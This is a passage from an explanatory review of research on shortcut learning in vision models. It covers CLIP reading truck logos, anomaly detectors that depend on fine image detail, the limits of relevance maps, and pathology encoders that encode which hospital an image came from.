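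SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network all use the ResNet-50 architecture, and their standard versions learn from ImageNet, so the differences between them probably come from the objective, including the augmentation. Random cropping, the group's explanation for the fish, is part of the augmentation, so it would count as an inductive bias only in the wide sense. The released networks also differ in training length and settings, so the optimiser may also have an effect.

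The supervised network also had an unfair advantage as a baseline. ImageNet's labels include these 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, so the network had already been trained on the test tasks. A fairer baseline would have learned from labels for other objects.

The data also matter. Kauffmann and colleagues mention in a footnote that earlier work had already found supervised models using logos to recognise garbage trucks. CLIP seems to use the logo more than their own supervised network does, but logos and garbage trucks are correlated in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on different photographs might not have used the logo.

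### Defects that disappear when images improve

For the anomaly detectors, the researchers changed the quality of the images. Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores a photograph by its pixelwise distance from the nearest normal photographs. They kept only the five MVTec product categories in which it reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines the share of defects a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct). The averages therefore describe only categories where the detector seemed to work well.

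A map of pixels can't separate a fine texture from a broad stain in the same place. The researchers therefore added a "virtual layer", which rewrites the image as a sum of waves and then turns it back into pixels. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign it to waves of different frequencies. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from a normal image by 3 and 1, which gives a squared distance of 10. We can write the same difference as a shift of 2 in both pixels plus a contrast of 1 and −1. The shift is a low frequency and accounts for 8 of the 10, while the contrast is a high frequency and accounts for the other 2.

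The maps placed much of the score on the actual defects, but also a noticeable part on irrelevant high-frequency details, such as the hairs of a toothbrush or the stripes in wood. The researchers predicted that the detector would fail if those details disappeared. They had shrunk the photographs with a crude method that copies single pixels and leaves the images grainy, so they tested the prediction by switching to a method that smooths them. D2Neighbors' average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Although the images were better, all the anomaly scores fell, and many defective products no longer reached the alarm threshold. The researchers don't report whether defective products still ranked above normal ones, as they did in the earlier example of a factory that bought a better camera. If they did, a new threshold would have restored much of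 the performance.

The researchers repeated the test with other distances and with PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. PatchCore compares features from a pre-trained image network patch by patch and scores each image by its most unusual patch. The last two columns show the results after they blurred the detector's input.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
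|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ₁ | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ₂ | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ₄ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The ℓ₁ distance sums the absolute differences between pixels, ℓ₂ sums their squares and ℓ₄ sums their fourth powers. Higher powers give large differences more weight. If 100 defective pixels each differ by 0.5 and 10,000 background pixels each differ by 0.1, the defect accounts for about 5% of the ℓ₁ score, 20% of the ℓ₂ score and 86% of the ℓ₄ score.

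Of the group's experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a model's structure, because the three versions of D2Neighbors store the same images and none uses an optimiser. The average results follow the expected order, but most of the difference comes from capsules, which lay on a rough surface. On these, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45 with ℓ₁ and only from 0.90 to 0.88 with ℓ₄. Without the capsules, the average drop is between 0.10 and 0.11 for all three distances. On bottles and toothbrushes, F1 fell more with ℓ₄ than with ℓ₁. The choice of distance can therefore matter a great deal, but a distance that limits the drop on one product may not do so on another.

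PatchCore's drop was also concentrated in one category, with its F1 falling from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes and by at most 0.04 elsewhere. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that its feature network responds strongly to the pattern of the bristles, so a few thin, bent bristles no longer stand out after smoothing. PatchCore differs from D2Neighbors in its features, pooling and treatment of position, so comparing the two doesn't show which of these makes PatchCore vulnerable.

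### Repairing the models

The group repaired CLIP without retraining it. They found the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text and removed them, then tested the truck classifier again:

| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
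| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered almost three quarters of the lost accuracy, and removing five recovered nearly all of it. Removing 20 also damaged features that the classifier needed. The group reports this repair only for trucks, so it is unclear whether it would help PubMedCLIP. Users who need CLIP to read signs or labels would presumably not want this repair.

The repair confirms that CLIP's extra errors depended on these feature maps, which a relevance map alone could not establish. But it doesn't explain why CLIP developed them. The cause could be the captions in the training data, the task of matching captions to images, or something about ResNet-50 that makes letters easy to detect. Removing the feature maps would help in every case, so a developer would have to retrain CLIP with one of these changed to find the cause.

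The repair for the anomaly detectors was a built-in blur filter with an 11 × 11 pixel window. F1 on the smoothed images rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The three distances performed almost identically after the repair, which suggests that high-frequency detail had caused most of the difference between them.

The blur is better evidence about causes than the modification of CLIP, because D2Neighbors doesn't learn features that need a separate explanation. Its sensitivity to fine detail follows from its formula, and changing the formula removed most of that sensitivity.

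Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a frequency filter like those in supervised networks. This explanation fits D2Neighbors, which works directly on pixels. It fits PatchCore less well, because PatchCore takes its features from a type of network normally trained on ImageNet's labels, yet it also improved when the researchers added a blur.

### What relevance maps can miss

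A relevance map divides an output among the input features, but a user usually wants to know how the output would change if a feature were absent. In the linear example with the two scans, the map showed both, though it may not in a nonlinear network. Suppose a unit adds the evidence from the lungs and the lettering, and its output levels off at 1. If each feature supplies evidence of 1, LRP assigns half of the output to each. Yet removing either feature alone would leave the output at 1.

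Maps may also favour features that stand out in the image. *Feature salience* (2026), which examined explanations using watermarks and changes in lightness, argues that they are driven by salience rather than by how informative a feature is for the task. Bright letters on a dark X-ray are highly salient, so if the argument holds for BiLRP, they could dominate a map even when the encoder relies on them only moderately.

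How much a misleading map would matter depends on the other evidence. For trucks, the experiments that added a logo and removed feature maps both support what the BiLRP maps suggested. For the detectors, the maps led to a correct prediction about resizing. For the COVID-19 scans, the evidence that lettering in particular is responsible comes from the maps, so a misleading map would weaken the argument most there.

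The number of examples is another limitation. The preprint says that the encoders rely on artefacts systematically, but it illustrates BiLRP with selected pairs of images and doesn't give the share of pairs whose similarity comes mainly from an artefact. Calculating that share would require a record of where the artefacts are in every image. The Clever Hans score from the group's earlier study of detectors used such records, but it had problems with noisy maps and small defects.

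Someone also has to interpret the maps. If a map highlights an angler's hands, the encoder might be responding to the person or to the way people hold a particular species. BiLRP's main advantage is that a developer can use it without first suspecting a specific artefact or choosing a later task. A developer could have found the lettering on the X-rays this way even if nobody had recorded each scan's source.

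### The hospital of origin in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan in different ways. Developers have trained large encoders, often called pathology foundation models, on images of these slices. Researchers who audit the encoders already suspect that a specific irrelevant feature, the hospital, influences them. They usually know which hospital each image came from, so they can measure this influence without relevance maps.

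Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine encoders, ranging from a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters to a vision transformer with 1.1 billion. For most encoders, a linear classifier could use the representation of a small patch of lung tumour to identify which of five sites the patch came from with over 90% accuracy. It could distinguish between two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. After stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours to a common standard, accuracy for most encoders was still above 80% for the five sites and 97% for the two hospitals.

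To test whether this information leads to wrong answers, the group trained linear classifiers to detect cancer in patches from the two Dutch hospitals. In one training set, half of each hospital's patches were cancerous. In the most extreme one, all the cancerous patches came from one hospital and all the normal patches from the other. The test set always had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy was above 90% with the balanced training set and below 50%, the level of guessing, with the most extreme one.

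Both cases used the same encoders, so the difference comes from the labelled data. The encoders must also have kept the features of cancer, or the balanced classifiers couldn't have done so well. But the encoders' representations made the hospital very easy to identify. For two of the four encoders that Kömen and colleagues examined more closely, the 10 directions with the most variance were enough to identify the hospital almost as well as the whole representation did. Cancerous patches from one hospital could be as far from the other hospital's cancerous patches as from normal patches from their own hospital. The group relates this to the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract.

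Encoders with a stronger hospital signal do not always cause more harm. Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow carried stronger traces of the hospital in the linear tests, but their cancer classifiers degraded slightly less when the training set was only partly skewed.

A different measure looks at which images an encoder places close together. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches of five types of cancer from five centres and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their robustness index is

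R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. The successor to an encoder was not always better. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and the older UNI 0.88, but Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and the older Phikon 0.84.

A neighbour that matches a patch in both cancer type and centre counts in both sums, which pulls the index towards 1 and can make it understate how strongly one of the two dominates. If 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours match in both, 10 only in cancer type and 15 only in centre, the index is 30/35, or about 0.86. Without the 20 that match in both, it would be 10/15, or about 0.67.

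de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong type. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is more direct evidence of a wrong reason than the ability to predict the centre, because it connects the centre to specific errors.

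*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to more encoders with a benchmark called PathoROB. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 encoders in that study had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Normalising the stains and also correcting the representations didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

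This correlation seems to contradict the claim that the learning machine misses the right features even when data are plentiful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data, because encoders with more training data are often also larger and newer. The nine encoders in the 2024 study also differed in data, objective and architecture. All nine revealed the hospital, so a single architecture is unlikely to be the cause, although the encoders may share a bias.

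*Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, an account of PathoROB on the news site analytica-world, adds that encoders trained on images together with text reports were among the best. A pathologist's report describes the disease and seldom the colour of the stain, so representing the stain does little to help an encoder match images to reports. CLIP's captions, by contrast, probably encouraged it to read logos. The effect of training with text therefore seems to depend on what the text mentions.

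Some results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and found UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN fairly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. In *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) trained cancer detectors on four hospitals and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. A linear classifier on KimiaNet, a network pre-trained with labels on tissue images, averaged 91.2% on the unseen hospital. Fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 97.2%, and varying the colours and sharpness of the training images raised it to 98.1%.

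These successes don't necessarily conflict with the other audits. A classifier can do well at a new hospital even if its encoder's features reveal which hospital an image came from, as long as hospital and diagnosis weren't correlated in the labelled data. Sikaroudi and colleagues sampled equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each slide with tumours, which removes much of that correlation. The hospitals may also differ in their patients, and Kömen and colleagues acknowledge that some of what identifies a hospital could be real biological variation, which an encoder ought to represent.

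The most informative result about causes comes from further training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained existing pathology encoders to be less sensitive to stain and scanner. The PathoROB robustness index rose for every encoder, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores converged towards about 0.9. The encoders' ability to distinguish biological classes changed comparatively little. With a different objective and different training pairs, the same networks could represent the tissue with much less influence from the hospital, which limits how much of that influence can be attributed to the architecture. The result doesn't explain how the hospital came to dominate the original representations.
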